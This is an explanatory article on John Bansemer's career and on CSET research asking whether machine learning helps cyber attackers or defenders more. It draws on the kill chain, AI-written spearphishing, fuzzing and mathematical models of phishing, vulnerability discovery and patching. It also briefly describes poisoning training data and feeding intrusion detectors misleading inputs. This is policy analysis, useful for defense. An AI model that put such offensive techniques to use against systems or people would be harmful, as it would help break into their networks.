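# John Bansemer on whether machine learning favors cyber attackers or defenders

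## Who John Bansemer is and what the offense-defense question asks

John Bansemer is a retired US Air Force lieutenant general who directed the CyberAI Project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organization. Machine learning software learns from data or trial and error instead of following rules written by hand. Bansemer's fullest published position on whether it helps cyber attackers or defenders more is in *Automating Cyber Attacks* (Buchanan, Bansemer and colleagues, 2020), which he wrote with four co-authors. They found no built-in advantage for either side, expected modest effects in the near term and thought much larger ones possible later.

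### Career

Bansemer had technical training and three decades of experience in military intelligence before he took up the question. He earned a degree in computer science and statistics from Roanoke College in 1987, joined the Air Force the same year, and earned a master's in computer science from James Madison University in 1999. The U.S. Air Force's biography *John D. Bansemer* lists several assignments close to the subject. He was chief of information warfare doctrine and policy at Air Force headquarters in 1999 and 2000, then spent three years with the 23rd Information Operations Squadron in Texas, the last two as its commander.

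His later posts were more senior and less specialized. He directed homeland defense on the National Security Council staff from 2005 to 2007 and intelligence for US European Command from 2012 to 2014. He then became deputy chief of the Central Security Service, which links the National Security Agency (NSA) with the armed forces' code-breaking units. From January 2016 he was assistant director of national intelligence for partner engagement, and he retired on March 1, 2019, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Alphabetical Biography Index*. The evidence in the 2020 report comes from published research and well-known cases, not from confidential information he learned in those jobs.

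In August 2019 the R Street Institute (2019), a free-market think tank in Washington, announced Bansemer as a non-resident senior fellow working on cyber issues and artificial intelligence. In the same period, CSET was setting up its CyberAI Project under Ben Buchanan, the first author of the 2020 report. Buchanan was still the project's director in January 2020, when MIT Technology Review's *Hackers will be the weapon of choice for governments in 2020* (2020) appeared. Bansemer was director by 2021 and remained so until at least March 2025.

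He later became a non-resident senior fellow, but CSET's profile *John Bansemer* now describes that role in the past tense and lists him among CSET's alumni. CSET's page on the CyberAI Project still names him as director, most likely because nobody has updated it. The profile lists him as a current adjunct professor at Georgetown's School of Foreign Service. No newer post was found.

### How much of the record is his own

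Very little of the work published under Bansemer's name shows his individual views on cyber attack and defense. The best evidence is *Soon, the hackers won't be human* (2021), a *Foreign Affairs* article he wrote alone to urge American investment in AI for defending critical infrastructure. CSET summarized it as covering both the use of AI in cyberattacks and its value for defense. The only other public statement in his own words from these years is a quotation in R Street's 2019 announcement, in which he called the technology landscape "incredibly interesting and dynamic" but took no position on this question. R Street's profile *John Bansemer* now describes him as a former fellow who wrote about cybersecurity and AI, but no R Street article under his name has surfaced.

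Co-authored work comes next, and the number and order of names matter. Bansemer is second of five authors on the 2020 report, which uses "we" throughout. He signed its conclusions, so it is reasonable to hold him to them, but nobody outside the group can tell which sentences he wrote or argued against. He and the CSET analyst Kyle Miller also contributed a piece to a report from the International Institute for Strategic Studies. Their piece is about the January 2025 release of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He is last of seven authors on a September report by Crichton, Reddy and colleagues (2025), which condenses more than 7,000 recommended practices from 52 documents into a single framework for organizations adopting AI. It has little to do with whether machine learning favors attackers or defenders.

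Reports that grew out of workshops reveal even less. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) has 17 names on its title page. Bansemer's is sixteenth, and he is not one of the five credited organizers. Such a report records what the specialists who took part could accept. This one also addresses a different subject. The CyberAI Project studied both how AI changes cybersecurity and how secure AI systems themselves are, and this report is about the second.

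Acknowledgments are the weakest evidence and should not be used to infer his opinions, since a person may help with a paper and still disagree with it. In *Hacking AI*, Lohn (2020) thanked Buchanan and Bansemer for support and guidance and took sole responsibility for the contents. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a study of AI and the cyber offense-defense balance from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), also thanks him. Lohn himself commented on drafts of the other 2020 report, but that does not make it a statement of his views.

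The agenda for the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Convening to Act*, a conference on AI in national security, lists Bansemer for ten minutes in a "lightning round" on March 28, 2025, but gives no topic. No transcript is public, and no podcast or press interview has turned up in which he takes a side. Any claim about his view therefore rests on one short article and one report by five people.

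### What the balance measures

The offense-defense balance is how easy and cheap it is to attack computer systems compared with protecting them. A technology shifts the balance toward offense if it helps attackers more than defenders, and toward defense if it helps defenders more.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists advantages that each side had before machine learning arrived. Attackers choose whom to strike, when, and for what purpose, and they need only one success. Defenders have to keep their systems running reliably while they protect them, and they tend to have more bureaucracy. But attackers have to get through every layer of defense, which takes time and may provoke escalation, and there are more defenders than attackers. Because both sides already had advantages, showing that machine learning is useful to attackers is not enough to show that it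 has shifted the balance.

"Who benefits?" is also hard to answer because benefit can be measured by cost, speed, success rate or damage. Buchanan and colleagues recount a historical case for each.

Automation can lower the labor cost of an attack. When Russian attackers blacked out parts of Ukraine in 2015, they worked the controls by hand, and each substation required its own operator. A year later they had a program, CRASHOVERRIDE, that could find and operate the circuit breakers automatically. Automation can also make attacks faster. An intruder spent months inside the computers of Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory starting in 1986, while the Morris Worm, a self-spreading program released soon afterward, disabled more than 2,000 machines in 15 hours. The Berkeley intruder tried known account names with obvious passwords, and his success rate was upwards of 5 percent. The automation in that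 case was on the defenders' side. They built systems to alert them whenever he touched a key machine, and eventually traced him to Hanover. The Russian attack known as NotPetya did billions of dollars in damage to companies and governments in 2017.

These measures can give different results for the same attack. The Conficker worm was a major success for offense by number of infections, but close to a failure by what its makers could do with it. It had infected millions of computers by November 2008, with instructions to contact a criminal website on December 1. When the computers did so, the surge of traffic crashed the site. Nobody used Conficker for a significant operation afterward, possibly because it had spread too far and drawn too much attention.

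CSET's *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) rejects a single answer for the related reason that attackers and defenders have too many different goals and too many ways of reaching them. A thief who wants to stay unnoticed for years and a saboteur who wants to cause an immediate blackout will value the same tool differently.

### The kill chain

Buchanan and colleagues made the broad question easier to examine by dividing an attack into stages, from choosing a target to achieving the goal. This sequence is called the kill chain. Researchers at the defense company Lockheed Martin set out the idea in 2010, and other organizations have since published more elaborate versions. The 2020 report uses six stages.

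In reconnaissance, the attacker picks a target and gathers information about its people and machines. In weaponization, the attacker combines malicious code with an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, or flaw, in the target's software. Delivery puts this combined code on the target's system, often through spearphishing, meaning deceptive messages tailored to a particular person or organization. Command and control is the communication channel the attacker uses to direct the planted code. In pivoting, the attacker uses the first compromised machine to reach more important ones. Actions on objective are the steps that carry out the operation's purpose, such as copying secrets or shutting down equipment.

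In real operations, attackers merge or skip stages, and Buchanan and colleagues concede that the model makes an attack look too linear. The model is still useful because each stage gives the defender a chance to stop the attack. This explains how attackers can need "only one success" and yet have to beat every defense.

Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at each of the six stages, with every outcome independent of the others. The whole attack would work against one organization one time in 64, but across a hundred similar organizations, the chance of at least one break-in would be about 79 percent. How strong the attacker seems therefore depends on whether we consider a single target or the whole group.

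Now suppose a new tool makes one stage certain to succeed. The chance of breaking into a single organization doubles to one in 32, and the chance of at least one break-in among the hundred rises to about 96 percent. A different tool might leave the chance of each break-in unchanged but halve the cost of each attempt, so that the same budget covers two hundred organizations. That also yields about 96 percent. The attacker has little reason to prefer one tool over the other, but a defender does. The first tool doubles the chance that an attempt on the defender's network succeeds, and better protection at the weakened stage would help directly. The second only increases the number of attempts. Real stages are not independent, and real attackers learn from failure and try again, so these figures are not predictions, but they show why anyone estimating "benefit" needs to state how it is measured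 and from whose point of view.

The stages also help separate gradual change from transformative change, which is the other half of the question about machine learning. Even a much better tool for one stage is a gradual improvement. Software that could decide how to proceed through several stages, work that now needs a human operator, would be closer to a transformation. One rough gauge is whether attackers still keep a command-and-control channel open. Buchanan and colleagues expect most attackers to do so until they can reliably automate the essential parts of an operation. The Morris Worm spread faster because it had no such channel, but its author could not control it, and it did far more damage than he had apparently intended. The gauge has limits, since a spy who wants documents needs a channel for sending them back, however independent the software becomes.

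### Rules and learning

Even without machine learning, attackers had rule-based automation, which is software that carries out steps its programmers wrote in advance. By 2020 such tools could scan networks, match known vulnerabilities to ready-made exploits, collect stored passwords and spread from machine to machine. CRASHOVERRIDE and NotPetya both used this kind of automation. Machine learning should therefore be compared with automation that already works well, and much of the hype that the 2020 report criticizes comes from comparing it with no automation at all.

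People still did the parts that nobody could reduce to rules. Writing exploits for previously unknown vulnerabilities and spearphishing were mostly human work, and sometimes people also had to decide what to steal. Chinese hackers who had gained access to the plans for the C-17, an American military cargo aircraft, could not copy everything without arousing suspicion and did not know which files were important. They sent lists of thousands of file names to Su Bin, a Chinese aviation expert living in Canada, who marked the ones worth taking. A simple rule could have copied every file of a certain type, but larger thefts are easier to notice.

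Buchanan and colleagues distinguish machine learning systems by their ability to change their own behavior to do better at some measurable objective. They add that this ability does not by definition make a system more powerful or more sophisticated. Their example is a program that guesses passwords.

A rule-based password-guessing program follows instructions that people have coded. It might combine common words from a dictionary or replace the letter "S" with a dollar sign. This is far more efficient than trying every possible combination, but the program is limited to the rules it was given. A machine learning version instead uses a collection of common passwords to learn which combinations of characters occur most often. It can keep adjusting based on which guesses succeed, or as new collections of stolen passwords become available.

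Which program does better depends on the circumstances. Suppose companies track their customers' most common passwords and steer people away from any that become too popular. The hand-written rules become outdated unless someone keeps revising them, while the learning program can adapt to customers' new habits. But if the attacker wants only a few accounts and can make only a few guesses, the learning program has too little data to improve, and the simpler program is the better choice. Buchanan and colleagues call this shortage of data a recurring problem in offensive operations. The example is a thought experiment, not a trial of two real programs, so it doesn't show how often each situation arises. That frequency matters because the first situation looks more like mass crime, and the second looks like careful espionage against a chosen target.

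The learning program also needs a score to improve. For password guessing, an easy choice is the number of accounts opened, perhaps weighted by each account's importance. Most operations have no such number. An attacker has to balance the risk of being caught against the risk of taking too long, and the right balance depends on the operation's purpose. Someone has to decide on that balance before a machine can learn to carry out the operation well.

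## 2020: gradual change with no built-in winner

In their 2020 report, Ben Buchanan, John Bansemer, Dakota Cary, Jack Lucas and Micah Musser assumed that attackers, especially states, are generally rational and will adopt machine learning only if it is simpler, cheaper or more effective than the rule-based tools they already have. Much of the report's forecast follows from this, because by 2020 many of those tools were free, easy to use and very good.

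### Automation that already worked

Buchanan and colleagues use the NotPetya attack to argue that a state wanting to cause similar havoc would have little reason to build something more complicated. NotPetya reached its first victims through the automatic update function of a tax program that was ubiquitous in Ukraine. It then spread by using a common credential-stealing tool and exploiting a powerful but already known vulnerability. It got into thousands of networks and did enormous damage before most IT departments knew they were under attack.

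NotPetya is good evidence about indiscriminate destruction but weaker evidence about most attackers. Buchanan and colleagues themselves say that the most common aim of an intrusion is to steal data, and a thief who wants to keep stealing has to be quiet and selective in ways that NotPetya was not. The record of past attacks also tends to make existing tools look sufficient, because it includes the attacks those tools made possible and omits operations that attackers gave up on as too laborious. Buchanan and colleagues do allow that their conclusion may change if current automation becomes less effective or machine learning becomes more accessible.

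### Four kinds of machine learning

The report sorts machine learning into four overlapping kinds. Supervised learning uses labeled examples, such as thousands of emails marked as spam or not spam. Defenders use it to detect suspicious network activity. Attackers might use it to recognize honeypots, which are decoy machines set up to study intruders. Both sides could also use it to decide which vulnerabilities to prioritize.

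Companies have more known flaws than they can fix, and many choose which to fix by a severity score from 0 to 10, which does not measure how likely anyone is to exploit the flaw. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that estimates that likelihood, fitted to 25,159 vulnerabilities published between June 2016 and June 2018. Attackers exploited 921 of them, or 3.7 percent, within a year, according to security companies' records. Each flaw starts at −6.18 and gains or loses points for 16 characteristics. For example, it gains 2.44 if it is in a Microsoft product and 2.00 if a ready-made attack kit includes an exploit for it. A total of x corresponds to a probability of exploitation within a year of 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). BlueKeep, a much-discussed flaw in Microsoft's Remote Desktop, totals 2.98, or a 95 percent chance.

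Buchanan and colleagues report that EPSS cut the number of flaws needing attention by 76 percent for the same level of security. They cite a companion study, which used a more elaborate model. Its journal version, *Improving vulnerability remediation through better exploit prediction*, by Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, compared that model with the common rule of fixing every flaw rated 7 or higher. The rule required about 34,500 fixes and the model about 7,900. But the rule covered 74 percent of the flaws that attackers exploited and the model only 69 percent, so the level of security was not quite the same. EPSS itself still spared defenders many fixes. At equal coverage, it required 29 to 86 percent fewer, depending on the severity cutoff, and 61 percent fewer at a cutoff of 7.

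Attackers could also use such scores to pick dangerous flaws that defenders have ranked low. Buchanan and colleagues take this possibility seriously. Jacobs and colleagues had raised a version of it, but called it "suggestive, at best."

The five authors use "adversarial learning" to mean systems that learn by trial and error to beat some other system, a looser definition than specialists use. They expect attackers to use it to find vulnerabilities and evade defenses. Programs called fuzzers already fed software many odd inputs and checked for crashes. Some newer ones keep the inputs that caused unexpected behavior, vary them at random and try again, which concentrates the search where it is getting results. By 2016 researchers had used a similar method to produce malicious code that learned which changes would hide it from antivirus software. How much of this counts as machine learning is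 debatable, and Buchanan and colleagues concede that people do not usually apply the term to American Fuzzy Lop, a strong free fuzzer of this newer type.

Generative learning produces new text, sound or images. They expected it to have some of the earliest effects, mainly in delivering attacks. They cite a 2019 Verizon study in which 78 percent of attackers conducting cyber-espionage used spearphishing. People still wrote most of the messages by hand. GPT-3, a text generator from OpenAI, could imitate an author's style after seeing a few examples. Better machine translation would remove the mistakes that give away many foreign phishing emails. They thought a generator would be worth adopting even if it saved only 80 percent of the work.

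Buchanan and colleagues took their experimental evidence from SNAP_R, a program that reads a Twitter user's recent posts and writes that person a tweet with a link. Seymour and Tully (2016), in *Weaponizing data science for social engineering*, tested it on 90 users and reported a success rate between 30 and 66 percent. Buchanan and colleagues quote only the higher figure. Bossetta (2018), in *A Simulated Cyberattack on Twitter*, adapted the program before the 2018 US midterm elections and sent links to 138 politically active users. Twenty-seven of them, or 20 percent, clicked before Twitter restricted the account.

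Both results are higher than the 5 to 14 percent that Seymour and Tully cited from earlier studies of large phishing campaigns, but they did not send human-written tweets to a comparable group. Bossetta had designed the "breaking news" picture and headline that appeared with his link, so the clicks were not due to the program alone. The links he sent were harmless, and a click on a malicious one would not always have led to a successful intrusion.

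Buchanan and colleagues also describe an actual crime. They say that in late 2019 a criminal cloned the voice of a British energy company's chief executive and persuaded an employee to transfer $243,000. The Wall Street Journal story they cite, *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019), gives different details. The call came in March, and the victim was the British chief executive, who thought he recognized the slight German accent of his boss at the parent company. The company's insurer attributed the voice to AI. Its fraud expert had tried a commercial voice generator on himself and found the result convincing. The case shows that such a fraud was probably feasible by 2019, but it was rare, since the insurer had handled no other claim of this kind.

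Most of the report's long-term expectations concern reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and collects rewards for good results. Researchers had worked since at least 2005 on teaching such systems to pivot through a network. Many of their systems needed a complete map of the network or exact success rates for each exploit, which a real intruder rarely has. Deep Exploit, a more practical tool for testing defenses, could scan a server, pick an exploit that would work on the first try and move on to other machines. The computing power such systems needed rose with the number of machines and exploits, but the five authors saw little reason to think this would stop progress.

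### Data, fragility and expertise

Three constraints made Buchanan and colleagues doubt that attackers would adopt these techniques quickly. One is that machine learning systems are fragile. An opponent can tamper with the data a system learns from, or feed the finished system inputs designed to mislead it. Researchers had fooled image classifiers with changes too small for a person to see, and a system that detects intruders may have the same weakness. The constraint affects both sides, since defenders could also mislead an attacker's system.

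Expertise was also scarce. Fewer people understood machine learning than offensive cyber operations, and fewer still understood both. Companies and governments competed for the same small group of researchers, often to work on more general applications. This constraint seems the most likely to fade, because once specialists package a tool, other people can use it without understanding how it works.

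The need for data bears most directly on whether attackers or defenders benefit from machine learning. Suppose an attacker wants to hide stolen files in a company's ordinary network traffic. A learning system needs data on that traffic, including its volume and timing. The company has this data in its logs, but the attacker usually has to break in to get it, and by then often has enough access to manage without machine learning. Buchanan and colleagues conclude that this need for data gives defenders an advantage.

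The dilemma is real but narrower than the five authors suggest, because it applies only to information attackers cannot get outside the target's network. SNAP_R worked from public tweets, and someone looking for flaws in a commercial program can buy a copy and fuzz it at home. The argument is therefore strong for the later stages of an attack, when intruders have to blend in and move around, and weaker for the earlier ones. The authors also apply it to spearphishing, on the grounds that a large campaign would seem to need access to an organization's internal emails. But their own example of GPT-3, which needed only a few samples of someone's writing, suggests that such access may not be necessary.

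Not all defenders benefit equally. Larger organizations tend to have larger networks and so more data to analyze, according to a later Lawfare article, and AI models tend to perform better with more data. A small company with few logs and nobody to study them benefits much less.

### Two time horizons

Buchanan and colleagues concluded that machine learning would not fundamentally alter the kill chain in the near to mid term. Attackers would use it for spearphishing and probably for finding vulnerabilities, and would rely on older tools for much of the rest. They thought reinforcement learning might be a "game changer" over the medium to long term.

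They named two developments that could speed this up. One was realistic simulation of large networks. A reinforcement learning system has to fail many times before it performs well, and on a live target those failures would alert the defenders. It could practice on a simulated network instead, provided the simulation reproduced the features that matter, such as vulnerable machines, trust relationships and traffic. Nobody knew how much data such a simulation would need. If it needed detailed data about a particular target, the attacker would again have to break in first. The other was for learning systems to keep improving in very complex environments, until they could adjust to a network as it changed.

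Their evidence for rapid improvement came from games. Some experts had thought a computer victory over the best human Go players was a decade away, but Google's AI laboratory DeepMind achieved it less than two years later. Observers then predicted that mastering the video game StarCraft II would take five years, and DeepMind's system reached grandmaster level in 18 months. These results are better evidence that experts underestimated the pace of research than that the skill would carry over to hacking. An intruder in someone else's network lacks the fixed rules, clear score and unlimited practice that a game provides.

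The time horizons have no dates, and they overlap. The five authors expect no fundamental change in the "mid-term" but think the situation might be radically different in the "medium" term. Elsewhere in the report, they call it imprudent to rule out a usable reinforcement learning system for attackers "within the next few years." These statements are compatible, since a usable tool need not transform anything, but together they are hard to prove wrong. It is easier to check the more specific judgments that spearphishing would be among the first things to change and that reinforcement learning would matter most later.

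### Is the question too broad?

Buchanan and colleagues also call the question of whether machine learning will benefit attackers or defenders "almost certainly far too broad to be useful," because many of the tools are dual-use. Software companies run fuzzers to find flaws before criminals do, but criminals can run them on the same software. The advantage usually goes to whoever uses a tool more effectively, which depends on money, computing power and trained staff.

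Rebecca Slayton, a professor of science and technology studies at Cornell University, had similarly argued in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017) that both offense and defense get easier as organizations become more skilled at managing complex technology. She supported her case with a cost-benefit analysis of Stuxnet, a cyber operation against Iran, in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* Buchanan and colleagues' claim that resources and skill decide the outcome is plausible, but they offer no such measurement and rely on general reasoning about tools such as fuzzers.

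Even if they are right about that, a new tool could still shift the odds in general. Suppose an attacker and a defender with equal skill and budgets both get the same new fuzzer. The attacker needs one flaw that is still open, while the defender has to find the flaws, write the patches and get customers to install them. One may well gain more than the other, and the offense-defense balance is supposed to capture that difference. The five authors make this kind of judgment themselves when they say that the need for data favors defenders.

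An overall estimate would also help governments decide how much to spend on defense and whether to restrict a powerful tool, since a restriction can affect attackers and defenders alike. Analysts have continued to offer such estimates, but their conclusions differ. CNAS warned in 2025 that the newest AI may disproportionately empower attackers, while the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicts short-term opportunities for offense and a long-term advantage for defense.

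Jenny Jun, a research fellow on CSET's CyberAI Project, wrote *How Will AI Change Cyber Operations?* for the online magazine War on the Rocks. Jun (2024) began with the US government's mixed messages. Army Cyber Command's chief technology officer had said that AI was starting to give the advantage back to defenders, while a White House executive order warned repeatedly about AI's offensive uses. She advised asking which targets become easier to exploit and which actors have a reason to use the new tools, instead of looking for a net winner.

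Her examples show how much this can change the answer. If AI finds a flaw before a product ships, the developer can fix it cheaply and defenders gain. If it finds the same flaw in a product already in wide use, patching may take months or years, and attackers gain in the meantime. Automated phishing is very useful to criminals who want as many victims as possible, but less so to spies with few targets and a strong need for secrecy. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies the same approach to a single group of targets, "trailing-edge" organizations with fewer resources. The concern is that AI could replace scarce skilled labor, leading to far more attacks.

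Jun's questions are better than the broad one for an official deciding whom to protect first. But someone deciding whether to restrict a tool still needs an overall estimate, because they have to weigh, for example, a gain for banks against a loss for small hospitals. Making that estimate requires answering Jun's questions first and deciding how much each target should count, which is a political choice. So the five authors were right that the broad question is a poor place to start, but "too broad to be useful" goes too far if it means that governments need no overall estimate.

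### Powerful states

Buchanan and colleagues suggested that machine learning in cyber operations may favor already powerful states and organizations more than it favors either attackers or defenders. Researchers had few large public datasets on cyber operations, and a state that wanted its own would need time and money to build them, as well as scarce specialists and a great deal of computing power. A state with these resources would become better at both attacking its rivals and defending itself against them. They therefore urged the United States to start developing machine learning tools for cyber operations early.

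The argument is stronger on who can build the tools than on what the tools will achieve. State-backed attackers often target large, well-funded organizations, which also have the most data to use in their defense, so the Lawfare article predicts that automation will change conflict between states least. If that is right, a state with the best tools could still gain little against its main rivals.

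Buchanan and colleagues also warned that the barriers might not last. Cloud companies were already renting out computing power, which gave more attackers access to it. Older hacking tools had ended up in packages that beginners could use, and the researchers thought some machine learning tools probably would too. Other states, including weak ones, could then use them against poorly defended targets such as local governments and critical infrastructure, and the powerful states would have to keep improving their tools and defenses to stay ahead.

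## 2021 and 2022: a call for AI-based defense and two colleagues' mathematical models

In 2021, Bansemer published his solo article in *Foreign Affairs*. In 2022, two of his CSET colleagues, Andrew Lohn and Krystal Jackson, modeled parts of the same question mathematically.

### Bansemer's article

Bansemer wanted the investment in AI to protect critical infrastructure from cybercriminals and state-sponsored hackers. Neither the article's published summary nor CSET's description of it indicates which side gains more. The call to invest in defense doesn't answer that question either, since someone might make it believing either that attackers were gaining an advantage or that defenders would get a better return on their spending.

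The 2020 report, which Bansemer wrote with four co-authors, was mostly about what attackers might do with machine learning and why many would not bother, whereas the article's recommendation is about defense, particularly of infrastructure. The article's title, *Soon, the hackers won't be human*, also sounds more urgent than a forecast of no fundamental change in the near to mid term. But magazine editors often write the headlines, so the title is weak evidence that he had shortened his timeline.

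In June 2021 Micah Musser, one of the 2020 co-authors, and Ashton Garriott published a CSET study of machine learning in cyber defense, on which Bansemer commented. Musser and Garriott expected incremental gains for defenders without further breakthroughs, and judged that the technology did not predominantly favor attackers or defenders. They thought some of its largest effects might come from making neglected defensive strategies available to more organizations.

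### Phishing

In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (2022), Lohn and Jackson started from simple models based on real data and changed the inputs to represent better AI. The equations are in a companion paper with almost the same title, *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022). They warned that the inputs, and even the form of the models, are too uncertain for precise forecasts. They mainly hoped to make people state their assumptions. They thanked Bansemer for feedback, but the conclusions are theirs.

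Their phishing model covers an attacker who wants at least one person in an organization to fall for a message before anyone raises the alarm. Let c be the chance that a recipient falls for a message, h the chance that a person reports it, m the chance that software flags it, and N the number of messages. The chance of an undetected break-in is then

[1 − (1 − c)^N] × [(1 − h)(1 − m)]^N

Each additional message raises the first bracket and lowers the second part, so the attacker has an optimal number of messages to send. Beyond that number, the added risk of discovery outweighs the added chance of a click.

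For ordinary phishing without AI, Lohn and Jackson set c at 3 percent, h at 1.5 percent and m at 1 percent. The attacker does best by sending 26 messages, which gives a 28 percent chance of getting in unnoticed. They then assume that AI writes as well as a human spearphisher, which raises c to 30 percent and lowers h to 0.5 percent. Nine messages then give an 84 percent chance. (The policy report's table leaves h at 1.5 percent in this case, but only the technical paper's value of 0.5 percent produces the 84 percent result.) If software also flags a quarter of the messages, the best number to send falls to two and the chance of success returns to 28 percent.

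From this, Lohn and Jackson conclude that AI may change little for organizations that skilled attackers already target. A person can write nine messages, or two, without AI. The greater danger is to organizations that were not worth an attacker's effort before. Lohn and Jackson used GPT-3 to write a personalized email about volunteering at a food bank for less than half a cent, and at that price an attacker can send personalized emails to thousands of obscure organizations.

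Defenders would need a 25-fold improvement in detection just to bring the attacker's chance of success back to 28 percent. With the improved detector and the old, clumsier messages, the same equation gives a chance of only about 3.5 percent, so better writing would still multiply the attacker's chance by eight. Lohn and Jackson say that 25 percent may be too optimistic.

The result also depends on what counts as failure. In the model, a single report ruins the campaign because defenders use it to find all the other messages. This assumption fits a spy, but an attacker who can do the damage before anyone reacts can ignore reports. For that attacker, 150 ordinary messages with a 3 percent click rate give a 99 percent chance of a foothold without any AI.

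### Finding vulnerabilities

The second model describes how quickly a tester finds new vulnerabilities in one piece of software. The rate after t weeks is C × t^(−α). C sets the starting rate, and α sets how quickly the rate falls as the easy vulnerabilities run out. Lohn and Jackson call a tester with a small α "creative" because it keeps finding new vulnerabilities after the easy ones are gone.

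They took values from two kinds of search: basic fuzzing and bug bounty programs, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. An 18-day fuzzing run against the video program FFmpeg had produced 400 distinct crashes, from which they estimated a C of about 85.5. They used an α of 3, within the range of 2 to 4 that studies gave for such fuzzers. The human contributors to bug bounty programs, as a group, had a C of about 6 and an α of about 0.4.

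If α is above 1, the total number of flaws a tester will ever find is limited. With these values, the fuzzer would find about 43 after the first week, almost all of them within months. If α is below 1, the total can grow without limit. The humans start far more slowly but would find about 107 in the first year and about 426 in ten years. Real software cannot contain infinitely many flaws, but Lohn and Jackson saw no sign that people were running out of flaws to find.

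They conclude that faster testing tools favor defenders, while more creative ones may favor attackers. If a tool works quickly but soon stops finding new flaws, a company can fix most of the flaws it can find before releasing a product. A more creative tool keeps finding flaws in software that millions of people already use, and defenders must try to patch each one before attackers exploit it. The two colleagues advise funders to aim for faster tools and to be cautious about more creative ones.

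How soon creativity matters, and therefore how urgent the advice is, depends on what "faster" means. Lohn and Jackson compare a system ten times as fast as the humans with a more creative one, whose α is ten times smaller. If "ten times as fast" means multiplying the starting rate by ten, the creative system needs more than 11 years to overtake the faster one's weekly rate. If it means doing ten weeks of searching in one, the creative system needs about 46 weeks.

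A bigger problem is that the model does not separate defenders' discoveries from attackers'. Attackers can no longer use a flaw that a defender has found and fixed, and the flaw was in the software whether or not anyone looked. More discovery does net harm only if attackers learn of flaws they would otherwise have missed, and do so faster than defenders can fix them. That is possible, but it depends on patching, and Lohn and Jackson did not connect this model to their model of patching.

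### The race between patch and exploit

In the third model, which has the clearest result, a system counts as exposed if it lacks the patch for a flaw and somebody has written an exploit for it. The exposed share on day t after a flaw becomes public is therefore the share of systems still unpatched, multiplied by the share of flaws that have an exploit by then.

About 78 percent of flaws already have a patch when they become public, and the model follows the other 22 percent. Three delays matter:

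- **Writing the patch.** The share of these flaws with a patch by day t is 1 − e^(−(t/18.2)^0.57). Developers finish many patches within days and leave some for months.
- **Installing it.** The share of systems that have installed an available patch after t days is 1 − e^(−t/144), which puts half of them at 100 days.
- **Writing the exploit.** The share of flaws with an exploit is 0.135 × t^0.349 × e^(−0.00079t), or about half by day 50. The curve comes from a public exploit archive, and the records of a private exploit developer fit it closely.

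With historical delays, exposure peaks at 41 percent on day 55 and falls to 8.5 percent after a year. Lohn and Jackson then shortened the delays one at a time. The table below shows the peaks they reported and day-100 shares calculated from their equations.

| Scenario | Peak exposure | Exposed on day 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Historical delays | 41% | about 37% |
| Patches written instantly | about 13% lower | about 31% |
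| Patches installed five times faster | about 25% lower | about 10% |
| Exploits written instantly | 100% at the start | about 60% |
| Exploits and patches both written instantly | 100% at the start | about 50% |

The last row shows why equal progress in writing patches and exploits does not cancel out. On day 100, with historical delays, about 60 percent of systems lack the patch and about 62 percent of flaws have an exploit. Multiplying the two gives an exposure of about 37 percent. Instant patch writing lowers the unpatched share only from 60 to 50 percent, because people still have to install the patch. Instant exploit writing raises the share of flaws with an exploit from 62 to 100 percent. Exposure therefore rises from about 37 to 50 percent, which Lohn and Jackson give as 30 percent more exposed systems. Administrators hesitate to install patches because a bad one can do as much harm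 as an attack, while an attacker whose exploit fails can usually try again.

Installing patches faster shortens the slowest step. Cutting the average wait from 144 days to 29 leaves only about 15 percent of systems unpatched on day 100. It has less effect on the peak, because the peak comes early, when many of these flaws still have no patch.

The policy report says that this change would decrease the number of exposed computers on day 100 "by 400 percent," and CSET's one-page summary, *Cyber Swords or Shields?*, repeats the phrase. A count cannot fall by more than 100 percent, and the equations give a drop from about 37 to 10 percent, so the phrase probably means a fourfold reduction, or about three quarters.

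The weakest input is the installation curve. It comes from a 2015 study which found that about half of all vulnerabilities had half of their patches installed within about 100 days. Lohn and Jackson applied that midpoint to every flaw and every system, although a phone that updates itself overnight gets patched much sooner than a hospital scanner that nobody may switch off. The average therefore hides the machines most likely to stay exposed. The ranking of the scenarios is more reliable than the percentages, because writing patches faster cannot help much as long as installing them takes much longer than writing them.

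### How the models compare with the 2020 report

Buchanan and colleagues had called the general question too broad to be useful, a view close to the one Lohn took in his 2025 brief for CSET. Lohn and Jackson avoided this problem by asking narrower questions with numerical answers, such as how exposure on day 100 changes if one delay gets shorter. Their method is easier to criticize than the general reasoning in the 2020 report, because a reader who thinks 144 days is wrong can put in another number.

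The two reports largely agree on phishing. Both expected AI to write convincing tailored messages, but neither expected this to transform the threat to organizations that skilled attackers were already targeting. Both also treat tools for finding flaws as useful to attackers and defenders. The 2020 report expected the advantage to usually go to whichever side used them more effectively, while Lohn and Jackson say it depends on the kind of tool.

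The two reports differ on patching. Lohn and Jackson say that equal improvement in writing patches and exploits gives attackers the advantage. This is the best argument in either report that a dual-use technology can still favor one side, though installing patches quickly would remove most of that advantage.

The models also leave out much of what the 2020 report covers. They describe how attackers get into a network, but not how they move through it or choose what to steal, which is where Buchanan and colleagues expected reinforcement learning to matter most. They omit the advantage defenders get from having better data about their own networks. They treat every flaw as equally worth exploiting and ignore the resources an attack requires. Because the models are separate, a large number of new flaws never slows the people who install patches.

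### What the 2026 figures add

By 2026 AI had produced something like that flood. VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers exploit, had counted 100,222 flaws recorded that year by November 13, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs*. Another tracker counted 48,150 for 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the surge to AI-assisted searching. According to Zero Day Clock, a public tracker of vulnerabilities, some of the surge occurred because more organizations may now issue the official identifiers.

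These totals cannot be used to test the discovery model, because the model describes one tester working on one program, while the totals cover many testers and programs, as well as new tools.

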